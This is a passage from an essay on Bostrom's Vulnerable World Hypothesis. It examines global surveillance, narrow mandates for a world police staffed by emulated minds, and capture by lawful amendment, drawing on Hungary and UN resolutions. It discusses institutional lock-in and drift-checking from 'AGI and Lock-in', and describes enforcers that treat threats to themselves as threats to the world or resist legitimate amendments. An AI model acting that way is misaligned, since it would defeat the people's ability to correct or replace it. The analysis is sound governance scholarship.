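The best-known argument for this kind of policing is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines, for example, that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists learned only later that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

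The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". The argument has five premises:

1. Technological development continues. Bostrom thinks that stopping it everywhere is hardly realistic and would be a catastrophe in itself.
2. It eventually gives people or states some new means of destruction that is very easy or very tempting to use.
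3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from destroying a city, which would mean over 8,000 people today.
4. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder.
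5. No global institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing.

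The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and nobody knows whether it is true. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrets leak, and other scientists rediscover them. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. If the plausible numbers span three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the number of attackers reduces it by only about a third of one order of magnitude.

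Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would need both preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to bind any state. Not every danger requires both. If nuclear weapons gave an overwhelming advantage to whoever struck first, the remedy would be a treaty with inspectors, and better domestic surveillance might even make war more likely. If millions of polluters were ruining the climate, governments could penalise them afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. Watching everyone is clearly necessary only for weapons that individuals can easily make.

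For that case Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI looks for suspicious activity and sends recordings of it to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about US$140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom's officers are ordinary people, but Shulman's copies would do the same job.

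### Bostrom's reservations and his critics

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name for the tag deliberately. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down unpopular beliefs, and make everyone cautious and conventional. He calls a system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". His argument is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and he does not try to weigh it against the reasons against doing so. The argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

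The argument does not depend on legitimacy. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would satisfy the hypothesis. A captured singleton could therefore prevent every catastrophe on the list, so preventing them is no evidence that an order is benign.

One objection is that very few people want a catastrophe. Most terrorists want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want the world to end are rarer, and perhaps less competent and less well connected. This is a good objection if devastation would take hundreds of separate attackers, but a poor one if a single small group could release a disease that kills billions. As Bostrom points out, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither killed on anything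 like that scale, perhaps because the weapons are hard to make, the groups were incompetent or existing policing works. Each explanation would justify a different amount of new policing.

Other critics argue that global surveillance and enforcement would be more dangerous than the threats they are meant to prevent. Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and a world government that killed the same share of the world's population would exceed Bostrom's own threshold for devastation. A surveillance state would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself, and it might suppress useful inventions that threatened its position. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues against Bostrom, and its author's later comments grant that he offers only one consideration and no overall verdict,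 but still reject his narrower claim. Bostrom's partial answer is that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a much worse one built in panic. That depends on who builds it, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect that the builders would be careful.

Repression might also create the people the police are looking for. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (Ćirković, 2025) names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence about real terrorists, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the risk only slightly. But the effect would count against surveillance, and Bostrom's cost estimate leaves it out.

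The most practical criticism is that less drastic measures exist. Vaccines, protective equipment and better air filters would make plagues less deadly, whoever released them. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers could avoid work that leads to dangerous ones. Bostrom recommends starting with limited steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines. He adds that such measures cover only some dangers and might work only for a time, but each reduces what a police force has to watch. Founders who had not tried them would find it hard to show that their order met Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of comparative benefit.

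### Four limits on a mandate

Suppose the founders have tried them, and a danger remains that only enforcers can prevent. A narrow mandate would then limit the enforcers in four ways:

- Its purpose would name the harm in terms that outsiders can check. "Engineered diseases able to kill a tenth of humanity" is a narrow purpose, and "serious threats to civilisation" is a broad one.
- Its permitted means would be a closed list, such as inspecting laboratories and seizing equipment. The enforcers could do nothing else, even if it would help.
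- Its evidence threshold would state how strong the evidence must be before the enforcers use each of those means.
- Its duration would state when each power ends.

A mandate can be narrow in one of these respects and very broad in another. If enforcers may act only to prevent plagues, but may do whatever that takes, on any suspicion and with no time limit, they have almost unlimited power.

Even the purpose of enforcement is hard to keep narrow. A mandate to stop only acts that would each devastate civilisation would not cover bombs made of glass and batteries, because each bomb destroys only one city. The devastation would come from hundreds of people independently bombing cities. The enforcers would therefore have to stop acts far below the threshold because many similar acts might follow. That is reasonable for city-destroying bombs, but people could make the same argument about ordinary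 explosives or rifles.

Limiting how long enforcement lasts is easier in principle. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a weapon and closes when an affordable defence appears. A charter could end the power to search for a particular pathogen once most people had a vaccine. But there may be no defence against some weapons, and the power to search for them would then have no natural end. Founders could still make that power lapse unless others renewed it, as earlier governments did with emergency powers.

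### One forbidden weapon may require seeing everything

How much enforcers must see to enforce a rule such as "no nuclear bombs" depends on how hard the weapon is to make. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on mines, reactors and enrichment plants because uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain and process. If people could make a nuclear bomb from a battery and a pane of glass, enforcers would have to look inside every kitchen to enforce the same rule.

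According to Bostrom, the chance of catching a plot depends on how long the preparations take, whether anyone can observe them, and whether they look different from innocent activity. Inspectors have many chances to notice a plot that takes a team a year and needs unusual equipment, but almost none to notice one that takes an afternoon and looks like cooking, unless they are already watching.

A world full of emulations would be close to the worst case for limited enforcement. If the mandate forbade only one kind of program, such as software that designs pathogens, someone could run it on any large computer, including those on which emulations live. To be sure that nobody was running it, the enforcers might have to read the contents of every computer, including the minds of the emulations running on them.

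Emulated inspectors have one advantage over human ones, which is that they can be made to forget what they saw. In Shulman's joint teams, inspectors see everything, report little more than whether they found a violation, and forget the rest when the operator resets them. Bostrom hopes for something similar from a design in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official receives only the information they need. Either design would keep a dissident's letters out of a government file, but would not restrict what the inspectors can be told to look for. A commander who can send them to look for pathogens could also send them to look for dissidents, and they could still report only yes or no.

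### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Watching everyone also produces false alarms. Suppose an order watches ten billion minds, of whom 100 are really plotting mass murder. Its test flags all 100 and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million, which would make it far more accurate than any existing way of predicting violence. The number of innocent people flagged would be about

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

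and the proportion of flagged people who are guilty would be

100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. The flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by a million. But the odds began at one in a hundred million, so a flagged person is still about 99 per cent likely to be innocent.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Flagged people who are guilty |
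|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 99% |

These figures assume that the enforcers test everyone once. If they tested everyone daily and the errors were independent, they would flag about 3.65 million innocent people a year. They could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss some plotters. If any one plotter could kill billions, the enforcers would be under constant pressure to accept more false alarms.

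Bostrom arrives at the same ratio. He expects that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". He does not endorse this, but the prediction is plausible, and simple arithmetic seems to support such a policy. If a plotter would kill a million people, a 1 per cent chance that someone is a plotter means 10,000 expected deaths, which seems to outweigh one person's freedom. But if a plotter could kill all ten billion people, even a one-in-a-billion suspicion means ten expected deaths. Enforcers allowed to weigh each case this way would have no evidence threshold, because high enough stakes would justify acting on any suspicion. The charter would have to fix the thresholds beforehand and forbid the enforcers to recalculate them.

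A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can justify a second look, a question or a short visit. Ten-minute visits to 10,000 innocent people would take about 70 days of their time in total, while detaining each of them for a year would take 10,000 years. If a few minutes' delay might be fatal, the enforcers could lock the suspect's equipment until someone had checked it. Bostrom mentions several similarly mild responses, including barring people under weak suspicion from the necessary materials and requiring only people on a list to wear the tag. Detention should require physical evidence, such as the pathogen itself, and a court's approval.

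A second test would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it wrongly confirmed suspicion in 1 of every 100 innocent cases, it would reduce the 10,000 innocent suspects to about 100, and half of the remaining suspects would be guilty. A second copy of the same template looking at the same recording would hardly help, because it would tend to repeat the first copy's mistakes. In one version of Bostrom's scheme, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording, which goes to the authorities if at least 10 of them think it deserves investigation. The citizens' errors would vary much more than those of identical copies, but because 10 votes are enough, the panel would protect only people whom nearly all its members considered harmless.

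### How mandates widen

Enforcers who began with these limits might not keep them, because people could redefine catastrophe. If the enforcers may stop a plague that would kill a billion people, it is hard to explain why they should ignore a war that would kill fifty million, and then a famine, or a political movement likely to start a war. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise researchers on existential risk for wanting to secure humanity against an ever wider range of things, including the spread of knowledge. They see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic sign that this leads to "pre-emptive global micro-policing".

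Idle capacity would also tend to expand enforcement, often for good reasons. Catastrophes are rare, so enforcers who watch every home for plague laboratories would mostly see other things, including parents beating their children. Many decent people would find it monstrous to forbid the enforcers to intervene. Bostrom thinks the Panopticon might pay for itself through ordinary crime prevention alone, and names child abuse among the outrages likely to make people accept closer surveillance. Each extension might save lives, but enough of them would turn the enforcers into a general police force for the world, when people had agreed only to a force against plagues.

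The enforcers could also come to treat threats to themselves as threats to the world. If they are the only safeguard against a plague, anything that weakens them makes a plague more likely. They could be weakened by a strike by the engineers who maintain their computers, a journalist who publishes their inspection schedule, or a court that orders half of them to stand down.

Resets keep an enforcer's values from drifting, but they would not stop its commanders from widening the definition of catastrophe in its instructions. A freshly started copy that trusts its commanders would follow the new definition as faithfully as the old one.

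### Two Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council has written general rules of this kind for every state several times, and two of its resolutions are useful comparisons. The Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001), against terrorism, on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Diplomats had agreed the text beforehand, and the meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations (2001). In April 2004 the Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Both resolutions bind every member state. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that adopting Resolution 1540 was faster than negotiating a treaty, but that the resolution did not authorise anyone to use force.

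| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent "terrorist acts", which it does not define | Keep three kinds of weapon from non-state actors, a term it defines |
| Means | Criminal laws, frozen assets, border controls, shared intelligence and other "necessary steps" | Laws, physical protection, and border and export controls |
| Evidence | No standard of proof for freezing assets | Left to national law |
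| Duration | No end date | No end date for states' duties, but two years at most for the committee |

The Council created a committee to monitor each resolution and told the committee for Resolution 1373 to define its own tasks. The resolution also noted links between terrorism and drugs, money-laundering and organised crime, so its subject was already expanding beyond terrorism when it passed.

Governments then supplied the missing definition themselves. ACHRS's *Defining Terrorism to Respect and Protect Human Rights* (2026), a summary of a report by the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, lists journalists, political opponents, minorities, aid workers, judges and lawyers among the victims of abuse. An earlier holder of that post, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, told UN News in *Security Council must do more to stop misuse of counter-terrorism laws* (2018) that governments were using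 such laws to silence legitimate dissent. In a United Nations report, she found that over 67 per cent of the messages her office sent about civil society in 2018 concerned counter-terrorism or other broad security charges. That figure is weak evidence of how common such charges are, because an office that deals with counter-terrorism will naturally hear about them. But the campaign group Front Line Defenders, which has no such focus, reported that 58 per cent of the human rights defenders charged in its own cases that year faced charges of this kind.

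The resolution did not cause all of this. Governments persecuted their critics under security laws long before 2001, and some would have continued without encouragement. But the Council gave them an international duty to act against a crime that each could define for itself.

Correcting the mandate has been very slow. In 2010 a United Nations rapporteur recommended replacing Resolution 1373, but the Council did not. *When fighting terror threatens human rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that in March 2026 delegations at the Human Rights Council still broadly agreed that the world urgently needed a precise definition of terrorism. *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) found that a review that summer had again left human rights protections weak. Meanwhile, the use of the term "terrorism" has kept broadening. The United States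 has designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations and fired missiles at boats that it says carry drugs. It did not need Resolution 1373 to do this. Ben Saul, the current rapporteur, told the Asser Institute in *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul* (2026) that the strikes are no different in principle from killing an alleged drug dealer on a street in Washington.

Resolution 1540 has stayed within its subject much better. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) notes that it does not rely on any definition of "terrorist". It bans activities involving particular weapons and expressly preserves states' rights under the existing weapons treaties. Its time limit has not held as well. The Council set up the committee for no longer than two years, but *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2022) announced an extension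 to November 2032, more than 28 years after the committee began. The members may well have been right to extend it, since the danger had not gone away. But the limit had the same weakness as the Enabling Act's, because the Council could extend it itself.

The comparison favours giving a world police mandates that name objects and activities, such as a list of pathogens, rather than a kind of enemy. In both cases, the Council had no police of its own, so a government that thought a demand excessive could delay complying. A force of copies, by contrast, would apply a single definition everywhere. This would stop each dictator from inventing one, but a bad definition would take effect everywhere at once.

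### Rivals to the order

Bostrom defined a singleton partly by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If an order must suppress its rivals to exist, a mandate limited to preventing catastrophe might seem impossible.

There is a case for including some rivals in the mandate. A second army of copies strong enough to defeat the first would restart the arms race that the order was meant to end. An attacker who destroyed the enforcers' computers could release a plague the next day. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep its own nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking out of a ban. People who left for space and armed themselves there would pose the same problem.

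The order's rivals may include a party that wants to replace the commanders, a region that wants its own police to do the inspections, or a campaign to abolish the enforcers because the danger has passed. All of these threaten the people in charge. If the mandate lets the enforcers suppress these rivals, the order is captured, because nobody can remove those who control it.

The definition requires only that a singleton be able to defeat threats to its highest decision-making agency, which need not be the police. If that agency is a world parliament together with its courts, a party that wins an election and dismisses every police commander has not threatened the singleton. The police could be authorized to stop anyone who attacks them or secretly builds a force able to overpower them, but not to act against people for voting, striking, suing or publishing.

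Such a rule depends on a rival's methods, which outsiders can observe, rather than on whether the rival's success would make the world less safe, which the enforcers would almost always believe. It is still hard to apply if a region that fears the enforcers openly trains a militia for self-defence. The region's people could reasonably regard the militia as their last protection against capture, but to the enforcers it would look like the beginning of a rival army. If the enforcers may disband it, the region has to trust the courts to restrain them. Otherwise, other regions will probably arm too, and once enough have, the order will no longer be a singleton.

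## Who may change the rules, and how

A region that can get a bad rule changed has less reason to arm itself against the police. The charter would need changing anyway, because its founders would write it in a hurry, before anyone had lived under such an order. The order can be corrected only if people can amend the charter and the enforcers then follow the amended version.

### Enforcers who have never heard of the amendment

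Suppose the founders scan a retired judge, brief her on the charter and save the result as a template. The charter lets enforcers search any laboratory without notice. Thirty years later the danger has shrunk, and voters amend the charter so that enforcers need a warrant from a local court. Every enforcer who starts work the next morning is a copy of the judge as she was thirty years ago. She remembers agreeing to carry out surprise searches and why she thought them essential, but a stranger tells her they are now illegal.

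A usurper who wanted to keep the police from noticing a takeover would also tell an emulated officer that the charter had changed. If she believes this readily, whoever briefs her can in effect change the charter by lying. If she is hard to convince, she and every other copy will resist a genuine amendment. Human officers would have followed the campaign for an amendment for months, argued about it with colleagues and perhaps voted. The emulated officer loses that experience because she is reset every day.

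Cryptography would help the emulation detect a false amendment. The amending assembly could sign each amendment with a secret key, and she could check the signature with a program saved alongside her. She would then know that the text was authentic, but she might still think, perhaps rightly, that it betrayed the order she gave up her biological life to protect, and that the people who passed it had forgotten why the order existed.

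Ending the resets would not be enough to solve this, because officers who are free to change their minds about the charter might decide, after thirty years in power, that elections are a nuisance. Resets preserve the founders' understanding of the charter, whether or not that understanding was wise. Bostrom and Shulman expect that exact copies of minds committed to a constitution could make institutions extremely stable, and they give both minority rights and tyrannical rule as examples of what such minds might enforce.

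### Three ways to make an amendment stick

Founders could look for templates who are loyal to the amendment procedure instead of the text. Such an enforcer has promised to carry out whatever charter the right bodies have lawfully adopted, so following an amendment keeps her promise. Similarly, American officials who swore in 1919 to support the Constitution did not have to swear again when women won the vote nationwide in 1920. This remedy takes little effort and does not require altering the template. But an enforcer who checks only whether an amendment was lawfully adopted will also help to abolish elections if the amendment calls for it.

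Another remedy is to save a new template after each major change. The operator could let one copy of the judge spend some months reading the debates and talking to people on both sides, and then save her. Copies made from that template would understand the amendment and might come to agree with it. However, whoever supervised those months could shape her loyalties as well as her knowledge, so every amendment would give a usurper a chance to tamper with her. Letting her earlier saved state veto the new one is a poor safeguard, because the earlier state objects to the amendment. Inspectors would have to ask the earlier state only whether her later self has changed in any way that the amendment does not explain.

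The founders could also have enforcers promise to obey a named court. Enforcers would then not have to judge amendments themselves, and the court could settle conflicts between amendments. But an enforcer who remembers only the court's name would obey whoever sits on it, so whoever controls the court would control the enforcers. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon 2020) shows that judges themselves fairly often attack democracy. Courts have banned opposition parties, removed presidential term limits and suppressed legislatures held by the opposition.

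A combination seems best. It would rely mainly on the emulations' loyalty to the procedure, with a court to rule on whether a vote had followed it. Operators would save new templates only every decade or so, after many small changes had accumulated. This arrangement depends on the procedure being hard to abuse.

### Storing a goal as a mind

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) examine in detail how an institution might keep its purposes unchanged. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They write mainly about AI, which they expect to arrive before emulations, but they treat emulated people as another way to build such institutions.

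The first proposed step is to store the goal as one or more whole minds. Written rules eventually have to be applied to cases their writers never imagined, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution could ask a stored mind. Digital error correction and copies in many places would keep the stored minds intact almost indefinitely.

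When a hard case arises, the institution starts a judge from the saved state, so she has had no time to drift, and tells her only what she needs to decide the case. The briefing might still sway her, so the institution starts several copies and gives each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies advise on how to brief the others, and then they all compare their conclusions. If the verdict depends on which argument a judge heard first, the judges would agree that something has gone wrong.

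Fresh copies can also check experienced ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving a fresh copy a short, accurate summary of what an experienced copy wants. If the fresh copy is confident that this would break a rule she never wanted broken, that is a sign that the experienced copy has drifted.

The warrant amendment would fail that test, because the judge of thirty years ago never wanted to give up surprise searches. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the difference between drift and a proper response to new information depends on the institution's goal. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the question by choosing safe but second-best options, keeping its judges away from troublesome arguments, or halting philosophy and technology altogether. They consider these measures possible but hope few institutions would want them.

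They are more favourable to an institution that can change only through "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They point out that a government able to prevent every revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. This means asking the stored judge whether people decided freely and by the agreed method, not whether she likes what they decided.

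*AGI and Lock-in* also compares checking that each subordinate still shares the institution's goal with checking that each still intends to do what a central interpreter wants. It argues that the second check would work better for complicated goals, because an unsure subordinate will ask, and because separate versions of the goal could diverge and lead to conflict. It suggests having several interpreters instead of one, so that a single failure does not ruin everything. If the amending bodies served as the interpreters, checking for loyalty to them would be much the same as checking for loyalty to the procedure.

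Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about keeping goals stable than about storing information or suppressing outside threats. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Emulations add two difficulties. Copies of one person could come into conflict because people partly want things for themselves, and human values drift in many unnecessary ways. They think modifying the emulations or strictly controlling them might compensate for this. Varying the briefings averages out errors in the briefings but leaves any bias that all the copies share.

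They warn that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too, so the whole institution might be a moral catastrophe. They hope that designers could build AI minds that such treatment would not harm, and they continue the analysis partly because unscrupulous people might build the institution anyway. Founders who used emulations could not rely on that hope, because an emulated judge has a human mind.

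### Capture by lawful amendment

*Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2013) describes how would-be autocrats erode democracy by amending or replacing constitutions. Military coups have fallen out of favour, so these leaders use subtle legal changes to make themselves hard to remove and to disable or pack the courts. The country still holds elections and is not fully authoritarian, but it is much less democratic than before. Landau's examples are Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela.

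Scheppele (2013), in *The Trajectory of Democracy*, described the Hungarian case to the United States Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. Scheppele had worked at Hungary's Constitutional Court in the 1990s and strongly opposed what the government had done to it. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote, which the election law turned into 68 per cent of the seats. Parliament had one chamber, which could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote.

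To make the constitution harder to replace, Hungary's parliament added a rule in 1995 that nobody could begin drafting a new one without a four-fifths vote. But a two-thirds majority could repeal that rule, and Fidesz did so a month into its term. It amended the old constitution twelve times in a year, removing most of the checks on its power. Then it drafted a new constitution in secret, gave parliament a month to debate it, and passed it with only its own bloc's votes and without a referendum.

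Fidesz also changed the Constitutional Court through steps that were all formally legal. It enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Nominees had previously needed the support of a majority of the parties in parliament, but now a two-thirds vote was enough to appoint them, and within three years the party had chosen nine of the 15. Ordinary citizens lost their unrestricted right to challenge laws. In March 2013 parliament barred the court from judging whether the substance of an amendment conflicted with the constitution's principles, and wrote into the constitution several laws that the court had struck down.

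Hungary was only partly captured, because its voters could still remove Fidesz, though it took them sixteen years. *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (Uitz 2026) reports that a new party, TISZA, won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026, again with 53 per cent of the vote. TISZA could then rewrite the constitution as easily as Fidesz had.

In July 2026 Hungary's parliament adopted an amendment that dismissed the president in a single sentence and brought back a retirement age that ended the terms of four Constitutional Court judges. It also restored some of the court's lost powers. The public had five days to comment on the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) objected that the government could have tried to impeach the president instead, although the Constitutional Court would have run the proceedings.

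Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, are more sympathetic. All three are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. They accept that a new government may have to remove officials who helped erode the rule of law, but they think it should first give detailed reasons and consult widely, which this government did not do. They object most to a clause that bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, because it will hurt the opposition more than the governing party.

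Enforcers loyal to the procedure would have carried out both governments' changes, while those loyal to the 1989 text would have stopped Fidesz. But if Fidesz had saved new templates under its own constitution, enforcers loyal to that text would have stopped the repairs in 2026.

Founders might therefore want enforcers who can recognise abuse. Scheppele's later article *Autocratic Legalism* describes one warning sign, an elected leader's sustained attack on the institutions meant to check that leader. TISZA's opponents could say its government fits this description too, since it removed a president and four judges. Telling the two governments apart takes political judgement, and a police force that decides for itself which lawful amendments to obey has taken over the power to amend.

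The safer course is to make the procedure harder for one group to control. Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) argues that the two-thirds rule failed in Hungary because people assumed it would force parties to compromise. In each of the last five elections, the winner took two thirds of the seats and did not need to compromise. Fidesz won the first four and TISZA the fifth. The article recommends a more proportional election law and a requirement that the most important changes be approved outside parliament, for example by referendum or, when local governments would lose powers, by those governments.

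Delaying amendments until after an election can also help. In Norway, one parliament receives a proposed amendment and only the next may adopt it. Under such a rule, Fidesz would have had to fight an election over its constitutional plans, which it had not mentioned in the 2010 campaign. A world charter could require approval from an elected assembly, from most regions and from voters directly, with an election between the proposal and the final vote.

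### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions contain a few rules that no majority may change. Germany's, written in 1949 after the Nazis had used legal powers to dismantle the Weimar Republic, forbids amendments that affect the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy. In several countries, judges also strike down amendments that conflict with the constitution's basic principles. Landau considers this doctrine easy for a would-be autocrat to avoid. In Hungary, the Fidesz party appointed most of the constitutional court's judges and then took away their power to review the substance of amendments.

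Copied enforcers would make unamendable clauses much harder to evade. An enforcer who is reset every morning to her original convictions could guard a permanent ban on slavery, or something terrible, for as long as computers run. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. Founders sure of their own decency might make permanent a practice that their descendants found just as shameful. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

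Whether any law can be permanent is an old puzzle. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, asks whether people can use a constitution's amendment clause to change the clause itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought they could not, and treated the change as a logical inference. The existing rule makes valid whatever people adopt by a certain method, such as a two-thirds vote. They then use a two-thirds vote to adopt a rule that only a four-fifths vote counts. The new rule follows from the old one but contradicts it, and the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contradict its premises if they are consistent.

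A popular reply, which Suber traces to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, separates two kinds of unlimited power. A continuing power can do anything at any time except permanently limit itself. A self-embracing power can also permanently limit itself, but is limited once it does. On this view there is no paradox, and the only question is which kind of power an amendment clause grants.

Suber does not think this removes the contradiction, but argues that law can tolerate paradox, though not immutable rules. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have used an amendment clause to amend itself, and lawyers hardly noticed a problem. In Suber's view, laws are ultimately valid because the people and officials accept them. If a later generation believes that no generation can bind its successors forever, it can repeal a clause written to be unchangeable, and courts will typically approve.

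Suber thought no legal system could sustain an immutable law. That is reassuring about ordinary constitutions, but it depends on officials who can change their minds. A world police could make such a law possible, because an operator would restore its enforcers' original opinions every day. Everyone else on Earth might agree to repeal an eternal clause and find a million copies still enforcing it.

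The founders should therefore protect very little in this way. The best candidates are the means of correcting everything else, such as fair elections, an independent court and the enforcers' duty to follow amendments. Even these should be open to change by some slow method, perhaps two worldwide votes ten years apart, in case the founders designed the elections badly. The charter's protective rules must also protect themselves from amendment, which Hungary's four-fifths rule did not do. The charter should not have an easy amendment method alongside a hard one. Suber describes a "see-saw" in which people use one method to amend another, then the second to amend the first, and so on until they reach the rules they want. A group that controlled only the easier method might manage this if each method could change the other.

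### What happens when amendment is too hard

The UN has one of the strictest amendment rules of any major institution. According to the UN, two thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for a change to the Charter, and two thirds of all member states must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment, including one to abolish its own veto.

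The Assembly has amended the Charter only in 1963, 1965 and 1971, and none of these amendments changed the veto. The last took effect in 1973. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the Security Council grew from eleven members to fifteen, and the votes it needs for a decision rose from seven to nine. The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Charter Amendments* explains that the 1963 changes brought the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council into balance with a larger membership.

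The holders of two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed without an amendment to the Charter, which still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. Enforcers loyal to the text would still reserve that seat for the Soviet Union.

National constitutions are more likely to end than to stay unchanged. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half last more than nineteen years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years across all countries since 1789, and finds that constitutions last longer if many groups helped to adopt them and if they are specific and fairly easy to amend. Norway's has lasted since 1814. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes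 a paper that Ginsburg and Melton wrote for its bicentenary. They found that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had lasted a hundred years, and judged that the best thing about Norway's was how easy it was to change.

One country is weak evidence, and cause and effect may run the other way, since peaceful countries can let their constitutions be amended easily because nobody abuses the process. Still, people who can repair a constitution are plausibly less likely to discard it.

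When a national constitution is too rigid, people often get rid of it, sometimes through a coup or a revolution, which is a terrible way to correct a mistake. A loyal world police would prevent this, so a rigid world charter would not end after nineteen years, as national constitutions typically do. Amendment would be the only way left to correct it. The founders should therefore make amendment much easier than the UN did, though harder for a single party than it was in Hungary.

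### Votes that can be copied

Any amendment procedure that relies on voting needs a rule about who can vote. If each person gets one vote and emulations count as persons, a faction can gain votes by making more emulations.

Suppose there are ten billion votes and a faction has 1 per cent of them, or 100 million. All its members are emulations, and they copy themselves while everyone else's numbers stay the same. After n doublings, the faction's share of the votes is

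0.01 × 2ⁿ / (0.01 × 2ⁿ + 0.99)

which passes one half when 2ⁿ is greater than 99. Seven doublings are enough, since 2⁷ is 128.

| Doublings | Faction's votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 1% |
| 3 | 800 million | 7% |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 24% |
| 6 | 6.4 billion | 39% |
| 7 | 12.8 billion | 56% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 72% |

A supermajority rule hardly helps. The faction needs one more doubling to pass two thirds, and ten in total to pass 90 per cent. A single person who began with one vote in ten billion would need 34 doublings for a majority. The need for hardware would slow this down, but copies that exist only to vote could run very slowly, or start on polling day. If rival factions copied themselves in reply, the result would depend mainly on who owned the most computers.

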